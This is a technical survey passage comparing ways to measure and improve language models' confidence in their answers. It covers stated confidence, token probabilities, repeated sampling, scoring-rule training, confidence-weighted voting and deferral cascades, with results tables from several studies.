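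Qwen3-8B was right 59% of the time on eight sets of mathematics questions and 45% of the time on eight sets of general questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.344 on the mathematics questions and 0.469 on the general ones. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.93 in both cases, so the model's average stated confidence apparently stayed about the same while its accuracy fell by 14 points.

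### Better results on trivia

Meyer and colleagues found much better self-reports in DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on short trivia questions. When the models gave a confidence score together with the answer, the score's AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, and its ECE was 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Sonnet. With only 99 answers per model, even a perfectly calibrated score would often have an ECE of about that size by chance.

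DeepSeek was well calibrated with one method but underconfident when it rated its answers in a second message. Its average confidence was then 78%, although 91% of the answers were right, and the ECE rose to 0.133.

DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet only eight, so the AUROC figures are uncertain. The marking software had also rejected some correct answers, such as "Hazell" where the reference was "James Hazell". After the researchers corrected these by hand, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%. Marking a right answer as wrong makes justified confidence look like overconfidence, which can make a good confidence score look bad. But the researchers checked only the answers marked wrong, so their corrections could only raise accuracy.

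In longer texts, stated confidence differed less between right and wrong claims. DeepSeek wrote 100 claims for short biographies and stated its confidence in each. Its confidence averaged 92% for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those that Wikipedia contradicted, though there were only five of the latter. A reader who saw 83% next to a contradicted claim would have had little reason to check it.

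### Leading models of 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 new multiple-choice questions. Some required mental arithmetic or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 0.367.

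Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and stating that figure every time would have given a Brier score of 0.143, which is worse than the score it got. But the test may overstate how well the high-scoring models judge their own answers, because a model can get much of its score by recognizing that a question is unknowable, which is easier than detecting a mistake in its own reasoning.

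*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports stated confidence for newer models. In one test, the models had to read values from pictures of charts, and each model gave 102 replies.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
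| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

Gemini made the most mistakes, and its stated confidence was almost the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol looks well calibrated, but a model that always reported 98% confidence would too. In a harder test, the models had to find facts in a folder full of irrelevant documents and were right 68% to 81% of the time. Sánchez writes that their stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong.

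*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a similar failure on the narrow task of matching written answers to the ages of the people who wrote them. The correlation between stated confidence and being right was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their average confidence was 68%, 62% and 88% respectively, so a confidence figure was better evidence of which model gave it than of whether the answer was right. A useful confidence figure should be low on a task that few people would expect a model to do well.

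The longest series of results comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Its public leaderboard reports calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between stated confidence and accuracy, which is at least as large as the plain average gap. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page was right 25.3% of the time and had a calibration error of 50 percentage points. On the late-2026 version, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate model was right 54.8% of the time and had an error of 39 points.

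That improvement doesn't prove that models have become better at judging their answers. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer, its calibration error falls from 65 points to 35 when its accuracy rises from 25% to 55%. The next two models on the late-2026 list had nearly the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. The model with the error of 20 can't have stated more than about 67% confidence on average, so it didn't state 90% for nearly everything, as models usually do.

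Anthropic also reported "a surprising number of cases" in its own tests where Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

The newest models named in these tests are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both of which now have newer versions. Results for those versions could differ, especially because results already vary so much between versions from the same company.

### Predicting success before trying

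Before starting a problem, a model can also estimate its chance of solving it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed unsuitable ones, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine of the 87, or 10%.

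The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved three of the eight problems where its estimate was 80% to 89%, but only two of the 42 where its estimate was below 60%. A mathematician could have used the estimates to decide where to start.

The researchers included a problem only if the model gave itself a high chance of solving it, so the list favours problems whose difficulty the model underestimated. This makes the overconfidence look worse than it would on a random selection. It can't easily account for a gap of 51 points, though, and anyone who asks a model to pick the problems it can solve will get a list with the same bias.

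### Changing the prompt

One remedy is to tell the model how its answers will be scored. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 0.7. The prompt also asks for a confidence figure and lists principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The points are only described in the prompt, and the method involves no training.

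These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. To calculate the ECE for all questions, the researchers made the model guess whenever it had declined to answer.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those | ECE, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | – |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | – |
| Keep the answers with the highest stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.172 |
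| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.104 |

The new prompt improved calibration but was slightly worse than a simple cutoff on ordinary stated confidence at deciding which answers to give. The researchers report that, averaged over three models, I-CALM was better than a cutoff at withholding wrong answers without also withholding right ones. Simply permitting "I don't know" had very different effects across models. GPT-5 mini still answered 29% of the questions, while Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

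### Rating the alternatives too

Wang and Stengel-Eskin use a model's contradictions to correct its confidence. A model that doesn't know when someone was born may give 60% to 1980 and also 60% to 1990 if it rates each claim separately. Both can't be right, so the figures need to come down. The method, called DINCO, works like this:

1. The model answers the question and produces several alternative answers.
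2. It rates each one in a separate conversation, so that it can't adjust the figures to fit each other.
3. A second model checks which alternatives really contradict the answer and which merely repeat each other, and these get less weight.
4. If the weighted ratings add up to more than 1, we divide the answer's rating by the total.
5. The final score is the average of this corrected rating and the answer's repeated-sample agreement.

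For the lease question, suppose the model gives 0.95 to 30 June, 0.80 to 31 March and 0.15 to 30 September. The total is 1.90, so the corrected confidence in 30 June is 0.95 / 1.90 = 0.50.

Most of the published results use P(True) as the rating. Two models were also tested with written numbers on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. "Corrected rating" is the result of step 4, and "DINCO" includes the averaging in step 5.

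| Method | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several guesses with numbers, in one reply | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Corrected rating | 0.213 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.595 |
| DINCO | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

The correction greatly reduced overconfidence but barely changed how well the confidence scores separated correct answers from wrong ones. DINCO's better AUROC with Gemini seems to come from the repeated samples, which reached 0.748 on their own. Dividing by the alternatives is therefore mainly useful for lowering inflated confidence when there are no marked answers to recalibrate with.

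### Training with a scoring rule

Rewarding a model only for right answers gives it no reason to state honest probabilities. Wang and colleagues describe a reward that does:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second part is the squared difference used in the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². The model gets the highest reward by stating c = p, and the p² term also rewards it for choosing answers that are more likely to be right. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.43 if it states 0.95 and 0.49 if it states 0.70.

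Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. A model that nearly always states a confidence of 0.9 or more will rarely try 0.3, so it gets few chances to learn when 0.3 would have been better. After training Qwen3-8B with this reward, Wang and colleagues found that its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

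The researchers therefore add a stage called CalibSFT before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence stated in each response with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With a success rate of 0.7, the target is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. They select equal numbers of responses for each target, so that low confidence figures are no longer rare. They then train the model to reproduce the confidence in all these responses, but the reasoning only in the right ones.

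All the training used mathematics problems. The general questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension, show how well the results transfer.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Maths: Brier | General: ECE | General: AUROC | General: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.344 | 0.72 | 0.332 | 0.469 | 0.66 | 0.452 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.73 | 0.311 | 0.515 | 0.64 | 0.503 |
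| Scoring rule | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.144 | 0.312 | 0.69 | 0.311 |
| CalibSFT, then scoring rule | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.128 | 0.182 | 0.71 | 0.232 |

On mathematics, the fully trained model was right 67% of the time. Stating 0.67 for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.220, much worse than the model's actual 0.128. On the general questions, it was right 46% of the time, and stating 0.46 for every answer would have scored 0.248, hardly worse than the model's 0.232. When trained with the scoring rule alone, the model scored worse than stating 0.46 every time would have. This kind of training clearly works on the subject it covers, but there is little sign yet that a model learns to judge its answers in general.

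The model's stated confidence was also less reliable when the researchers trained it to write low, medium or high instead of a probability with two decimals. The ECE on mathematics was 0.159, compared with 0.086 for probabilities, and the AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.86.

### Teaching a model to state its repeated-sample agreement

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if a model could learn to predict the result and state it in one reply. Cacioli set out to test this with Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the results determined the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% to 95%.

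Cacioli registered the plan in advance, including a rule to train only on questions whose most common answer was right. The test failed. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The rule had removed nearly all the questions with low confidence targets, so the model had little to learn except to write 95%.

Cacioli then dropped the rule and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control version trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The model trained on the real targets gave either 5% or 95% as its confidence for almost every answer. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% and 77% of those it gave 95%, which makes the ECE about 0.18. Someone with graded answers could correct this by reading 5% as 22% and 95% as 77%. The model's accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, which is harder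 to fix. This version was not planned in advance, so it needs a fresh test.

The paper compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples, but the 0.999 is no evidence that agreement between samples predicts a right answer. Cacioli's score is the number of samples that match the reference answer. If the model gives the same wrong date ten times, its agreement is 1 but Cacioli's score is 0. A count of right answers predicts very well whether another answer to the same question is right, especially since this model got 85% of the training questions right either every time or never. Nobody could calculate the score for a question whose answer is unknown, either.

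The training targets have the same problem. Gemma learned to predict its success rate, as in the P(IK) experiments, rather than how often its answers agree. Training on agreement, as in the first stage of EliCal, would need no reference answers, but the model would learn to report high confidence in mistakes it makes consistently.

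## Which source does best on the same answers, and do combinations help?

Published comparisons of stated confidence and token probability contradict each other. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated, while Shiyu Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probability did better on questions about less common facts. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among samples beat stated confidence. These researchers used different models and questions. They also measured token probability in different ways, which alone can reverse the result.

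Models often give a different answer when the prompt changes. A study that uses one prompt to get stated confidence and another to get token probabilities may therefore compare scores for different answers. Even when the answer is the same, its token probability depends on the text before it. According to a review by Kim and Kang, some researchers measure the probability under the prompt that produced the answer, others under a prompt that also asks for confidence, and some don't report which text they used.

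### One answer under different prompts

Kim and Kang measured how much this choice matters. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 questions each. A model first wrote a short answer and the probability that it was right, in a single reply. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated probability and the mark for right or wrong fixed, and computed the length-normalized token probability of that answer after different texts. These are the averages over the 20 combinations:

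| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The last two rows have almost the same ECE, but their errors are in opposite directions. After the question alone, the average token probability was 0.149, too low in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it was 0.732, too high in all 20. Within a combination, changing the text moved the gap between the two sources' ECE by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the original gap of 0.304. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed which source was better calibrated.

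The AUROC gap changed by 0.189, compared with an original gap of 0.145, and again there were eight clear reversals. Token probability ranked the answers better after the original prompt in all 20 combinations. Recalibration can't produce such a change in AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order.

Most of the AUROC change came from the instruction. When the researchers added a request for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, the average AUROC gap went from 0.15 in favour of stated confidence to 0.02 in favour of token probability. A likely reason is the wording problem from the "Paris" example, since a chat model may be about to write a full sentence after a bare question. Consistent with this, the gap moved by only 0.043 with lettered options, which avoid that problem, and the better-ranking source never changed.

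The effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. When a model must decide whether to give an answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probability under the prompt that produced that answer. In that setting, token probability was better on average than stated confidence for both calibration and ranking.

Other choices can matter too. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting answers that contain it, moved the ECE gap by 0.181 when the researchers read token probability after the question alone, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. Their checklist asks anyone who compares the two sources to report:

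- the prompt and settings that produced the answer;
- the full prompt under which they read the token probability, and where the answer starts in it;
- whether the token probability and the mark both refer to the model's own answer;
- how they combined the probabilities of the tokens;
- the rule for marking answers and the format of the answers;
- a ranking measure such as AUROC next to ECE, and how they grouped the answers for ECE;
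- an uncertainty interval for the difference between the sources.

If the model rates an answer it didn't produce, the report should also give that answer's source and exact wording. Stated confidence was 11 percentage points higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for an accepted alternative. Confidence was only 6 points higher for a correct answer than for another model's plausible wrong answer, so these models would have been poor at using stated confidence to check each other's answers.

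### Results from other comparisons

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), reading comprehension (SQuAD), trivia and school mathematics. The table gives ECE first and AUROC second.

| Score | BoolQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
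| Stated confidence, one reply | 0.183 / 0.646 | 0.124 / 0.573 | 0.309 / 0.700 | 0.335 / 0.548 |
| Token probability | 0.203 / 0.673 | 0.122 / 0.836 | 0.147 / 0.841 | 0.104 / 0.838 |
| Similarity of five samples | – | 0.149 / 0.758 | 0.134 / 0.793 | – |
| CoCoA | 0.160 / 0.687 | 0.062 / 0.844 | 0.167 / 0.841 | 0.081 / 0.786 |

Token probability ranked answers better than stated confidence on all four sets and was better calibrated on three, although on SQuAD the difference in ECE was tiny. The researchers rescaled the token scores to run from 0 to 1 over the test questions, and a different rescaling would have given a different ECE, which weakens the calibration result. Token probability and stated confidence were also measured on different answers. On the trivia questions, the model was right 50% of the time when it had to state its confidence and 61% when it didn't.

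CoCoA combines token probability with repeated sampling. It multiplies −ln(probability of the answer) by the answer's average difference in meaning from ten further samples, and a higher product means less confidence. If all ten samples mean the same as the answer, the product is zero, so improbable wording doesn't lower confidence. But a mistake that the model makes every time also gets full confidence. CoCoA had the lowest ECE on SQuAD and GSM8K, although token probability alone ranked the answers better on GSM8K.

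Xia and colleagues compared ten methods on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with up to 123 billion parameters. Besides calibration and ranking, they measured whether confidence changes when it should. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Sensitivity is how much more the confidence differs between answers from the largest and smallest groups than between answers within the largest group. These are some of their results on science questions (SciQ) and questions about obscure facts (PopQA):

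| Method | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: AUROC | SciQ: sensitivity | PopQA: ECE | PopQA: AUROC | PopQA: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| P(IK), trained on the question | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| SAPLMA, trained on question and answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

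Among the sources that need no training, token probability was best calibrated on SciQ and P(True) on PopQA, while P(True) ranked answers best on SciQ and token probability on PopQA. SAPLMA, a predictor that uses the model's activations at the end of the answer, ranked answers best of the five on both sets. Stated confidence was last or tied for last on calibration and last on ranking. It was very steady when the researchers reworded the prompt, but that is less impressive because it also barely changed when the answer itself changed.

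Sensitivity has no obvious ideal value, because two different answers can deserve the same confidence. P(IK) is based only on the question, so its sensitivity is zero and it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues left out agreement among repeated samples because their new measures also depend on repeated samples.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) reports a large comparison outside English. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered AfriMMLU, a set of 500 four-option exam questions that translators put into 16 African languages. Grimbly took the token probability from the option letters.

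Token probability was better calibrated than stated confidence in the African languages, with an ECE of 0.429 against 0.561, and the two were nearly equal in English. Token probability also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.54 in the African languages and 0.82 against 0.71 in English. The two prompts led the models to the same option on only 73% of the African-language questions, but stated confidence was still worse calibrated on the questions where the options matched.

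An AUROC of 0.60 isn't much use in practice. If a model may decline the questions it is least sure of but must keep its error rate no higher than in English, it could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions using token probability. With perfect ranking of the same answers, it could answer 50.8%. Recalibration cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the 7.6% almost unchanged. Some of the poor ranking may come from difficulty rather than language, because the AUROC was 0.54 on the hardest tenth of the English questions.

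Grimbly also sampled ten single-letter answers per question, without written reasoning, and their agreement behaved much like token probability.

Token probability therefore has the better record for ranking, provided it is measured after a suitable prompt. It also did at least as well on calibration in most of these tests. But nearly all the answers were short, and most of the models were open. Token probability could easily lose its lead after a long chain of reasoning, which tends to make right and wrong answers look equally certain.

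### A predictor trained on several models' answers

Combining sources makes sense if each contains information the others lack. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) tested a method called Calib-n in *Influences on LLM Calibration*. They trained BERT, a small separate language model, to read a question and several models' answers and estimate the probability that each answer is right. Because BERT reads all the answers, it can learn to lower its confidence when the models disagree. A version called Calib-1 reads only one model's answers.

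The study covered 12 models, four prompt styles and four sets of questions, with about 1,000 to 2,000 marked training questions per set. The gain in calibration was large. For Llama 3.1 70B on Natural Questions, with a prompt that asked for confidence, the ECE was 0.435 for stated confidence, 0.301 for token probability and 0.062 for Calib-n.

Most of that gain comes from training on marked answers rather than from agreement. On Natural Questions, with five large models and the usual log loss, Calib-n had a lower Brier score than Calib-1 in 16 of 20 combinations of model and prompt, but the average difference was only 0.008. It shrank to 0.003 with focal loss, which puts more weight on answers where the prediction was far off. Across the whole study, Calib-1 with focal loss won the most comparisons.

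Calib-n also wasn't always better at choosing which answers to keep, which Xia and colleagues measured by the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage. For all five large models, plain token probability did better than Calib-n with two of the prompt styles and worse with the other two, which contained solved examples or asked for written reasoning. A user who only needs to drop the worst answers may gain nothing from Calib-n's extra training.

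### Confidence-weighted voting

Repeated samples can also vote with unequal weights. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, call this confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC). The model writes several solutions and rates each one, and a solution with confidence c gets the weight

weight = e^(c / T) / (sum of e^(c / T) over all the solutions)

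The answer with the largest total weight wins. The researchers tune a temperature, T, on marked questions. A very large T gives every solution the same weight, while a T close to zero makes the result depend only on the most confident solution.

Suppose three of five attempts at the lease question give 31 March with a confidence of 0.5, and two give 30 June with 0.9. With T = 0.5, each vote for 31 March counts e^1 = 2.72 and each vote for 30 June counts e^1.8 = 6.05. The totals are 8.2 and 12.1, so 30 June wins although it has fewer votes.

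The researchers tested nine open models on four sets of reasoning questions. P(True) gave the best ratings. Ten solutions weighted by these ratings were about as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones. That is 46% fewer solutions, and rating each one takes very little extra computation. When both methods used ten solutions, weighting improved accuracy by about 1% in relative terms, so its main benefit is saving computation.

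The best calibrated rating was the least useful for voting. After temperature scaling, a stated 0 or 1 had an ECE of 0.005, compared with 0.030 for P(True), but saved only 10% of the samples. Calibration mostly reflects differences between questions. If a model gets 95% of its attempts right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, and rates every attempt 0.95 or 0.05 accordingly, its ratings are perfectly calibrated. But all attempts at the same question get the same weight, so the ratings don't change the vote.

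A rating is useful for voting if it tends to be higher for a right answer than for a wrong answer to the same question. The right answer got the higher rating in 62.3% of such pairs with P(True) and 52.2% with the stated 0 or 1, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the best rating is therefore a weak way to choose between competing solutions. Taubenfeld and colleagues evaluated the chosen answers but didn't test whether the winner's weighted share would be a better measure of confidence than its ordinary vote share.

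### Combining the confidence of two models

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied two models that discuss a question. Each model answers and gets a confidence score, based on either token probabilities or its own statement. It then reads the other's reasoning and answers again. The method, called confidence-gated fusion, works like this:

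1. Recalibrate all the confidence scores with marked answers.
2. Keep a model's second answer only if its confidence rose by more than a fitted threshold. Otherwise go back to its first answer.
3. If the two remaining answers agree, multiply their odds.
4. If they differ, choose the more confident one and divide its odds by the other's.

With confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, the odds are 4 and 2.33. If the models agree, the combined odds are 9.3, which is a probability of 0.90. If they disagree, the odds are 1.7 and the probability is 0.63.

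The models make some of the same mistakes and have read each other's reasoning, so treating them as independent gave overconfident results. Elahi and colleagues corrected this by raising the combined odds to a power w, which they fitted on marked answers. A w of 1 means the evidence is independent, and the fitted value was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. In the example, the median w lowers the probability after agreement from 0.90 to 0.81, only one percentage point above the first model's 0.80.

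Over 30 pairs of open models, the correction cut the ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. The correction is temperature scaling with T = 1 / w, so it hardly changed the ranking. The combination itself had already improved the ranking. Compared with discussing only the questions on which the models disagreed, it raised the area under the accuracy-coverage curve by a median of 2.4 percentage points with token probabilities and 2.2 with stated confidence.

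The Brier score improved more modestly. On yes-or-no questions with token probabilities, it fell from 0.154 for the better single model to 0.132 for the pair, and it fell by about 0.01 on the four other sets. Combining confidence didn't reliably make the answers more accurate, and on MMLU an ordinary discussion improved accuracy more.

### Human labels and a classifier

Averaging is a more cautious way to combine sources than multiplying odds. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, use it to join human labels with the probabilities of a classifier, a model that assigns labels. Each person's vote first becomes a set of probabilities. The chosen label gets P, the average share of annotators who agree with the majority, and the other labels split the rest equally. The confidence in a label is then

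confidence = (w₀ × classifier's probability + sum of wᵢ × probability from annotator i) / (w₀ + sum of wᵢ)

An annotator who agrees with the others more often gets a larger weight wᵢ. The classifier's weight w₀ depends on how often it matches the majority and on the average number of annotators per item. Both kinds of weight can be computed without reference answers.

Suppose there are ten labels and P is 0.9. One annotator, with weight 0.8, labels an image as a cat, and another, with weight 0.6, labels it as a dog. The classifier has weight 1 and gives 0.7 to cat and 0.2 to dog. The confidence in cat is (0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.011) / 2.4 = 0.59 and the confidence in dog is 0.31, whereas vote share alone would give a tie.

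Goh and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 small photographs with ten possible labels. To make the task realistic, they started with the least accurate of the available annotators and added better ones until every image had at least one label. The majority label was wrong on about 4% of the images. We can calculate from the published results how many of these errors each score found among the images it rated lowest:

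| Score | Errors in the lowest 100 | Errors in the lowest 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Human vote share | 25 | 83 |
| Classifier's probability | 87 | 255 |
| CROWDLAB | 83 | 275 |

The classifier was far better than the vote share at finding wrong labels, and adding the human votes helped only in the longer list. But many images had just one annotator, so their vote share was 1 whether the label was right or wrong. With about 50 annotators per image, simple agreement was highly accurate. The classifier learned from the majority labels of these same annotators, although never from the image it was scoring, so its success came from combining what many people had said about similar images.

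This is the closest comparison so far between human readers and a model's internal score on the same items, but it uses an image classifier and very few readers per image. Baan and colleagues also compared human vote shares with a model's probabilities, but they used the same votes to decide which answer counted as correct. None of the studies described so far compares independent human readers with a language model's token probabilities on questions that have a separate reference answer.

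### Deciding when to defer

A confidence score can also be used to decide which questions go to a stronger model or a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) do this when a model judges which of two texts people would prefer. The model's answer counts as correct if it matches the majority human preference.

Their confidence score uses "simulated annotators". The researchers write five prompts, each containing five examples of choices made by one real annotator. The model judges the new pair under every prompt, and the score is the average token probability of the leading choice. These are the results for GPT-4-turbo on chatbot replies (AlpacaEval) and summaries (TL;DR):

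| Confidence score | AlpacaEval: ECE | AlpacaEval: AUROC | TL;DR: ECE | TL;DR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one prompt | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts with random choices | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts with real annotators' choices | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Token probability and stated confidence were equally overconfident, and token probability again ranked better. In the control row with random choices, a coin toss replaced the annotators' preferences in the examples. This control achieved 85% of the improvement in ECE on AlpacaEval and 75% on TL;DR, so most of the benefit seems to come from using several prompts with examples, and less from imitating particular people.

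Jung and colleagues then choose a cutoff using a few hundred pairs with known human preferences. They start with a very strict cutoff and lower it gradually. At each cutoff they calculate an upper limit for the true error rate, which allows for chance in the sample, and they stop before that limit passes the target. Suppose the target is 10% and 200 pairs lie above the cutoff. With 12 errors, the measured rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the cutoff is acceptable. With 15 errors, the measured rate is still only 7.5%, but the cutoff is rejected because the upper limit is about 10.5%.

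The system uses three models, starting with the cheapest. Mistral 7B judges first, GPT-3.5 gets the pairs on which Mistral isn't confident enough, and GPT-4 gets what remains. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system gives no judgement. On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the system judged 63.2% of the pairs. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, slightly more than the 90% that the method guarantees. Accepting every GPT-4 judgement with a confidence above 0.85 met the target in only 0.1% of the splits.

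The guarantee applies to the average error rate over all accepted pairs, so some kinds of pairs can have a much higher rate. It also assumes that new pairs resemble the marked ones. In a test where the marked and new pairs used texts from different chatbots, the system still met its targets more than 90% of the time.

Human annotators also agreed less on the pairs the system declined to judge. On average, 81.5% of them chose the majority preference on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the pairs it judged. Adding more simulated annotators made little difference. With only one, the system still judged 60.9% of the pairs, at less than a quarter of the cost.

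### What each source needs

The table lists what each source needs to produce a score. Every source also needs marked answers to check or correct its scale. The error figures come from the tests in this and earlier sections, which used different questions and models, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

| Source | Model access | Model calls per question | Human time | Marked answers | Typical ECE |
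|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human vote share | None | None | Several readers per question | None | About 0.12, usually too low |
| Dawid-Skene on human votes | None | None | At least three readers on many shared questions | None | About 0.14, usually too high |
| Cross-model agreement | Text from several models | One per model | None | None | 0.02 and 0.09 in two tests |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | One | None | None | 0.04 to 0.62, usually too high |
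| P(True) | Token probabilities | Two | None | None | 0.04 to 0.33 |
| Repeated-sample agreement | Text | About 5 to 20, or more | None | None | 0.04 on mathematics, 0.14 on other questions |
| Self-reported confidence | Text | One or two | None | None | 0.03 on easy trivia, up to 0.78 on hard questions |
| Trained predictor | Text or activations | One, plus the predictor | Marking the training answers | About 1,000 or more | 0.02 to 0.15 on familiar kinds of questions |
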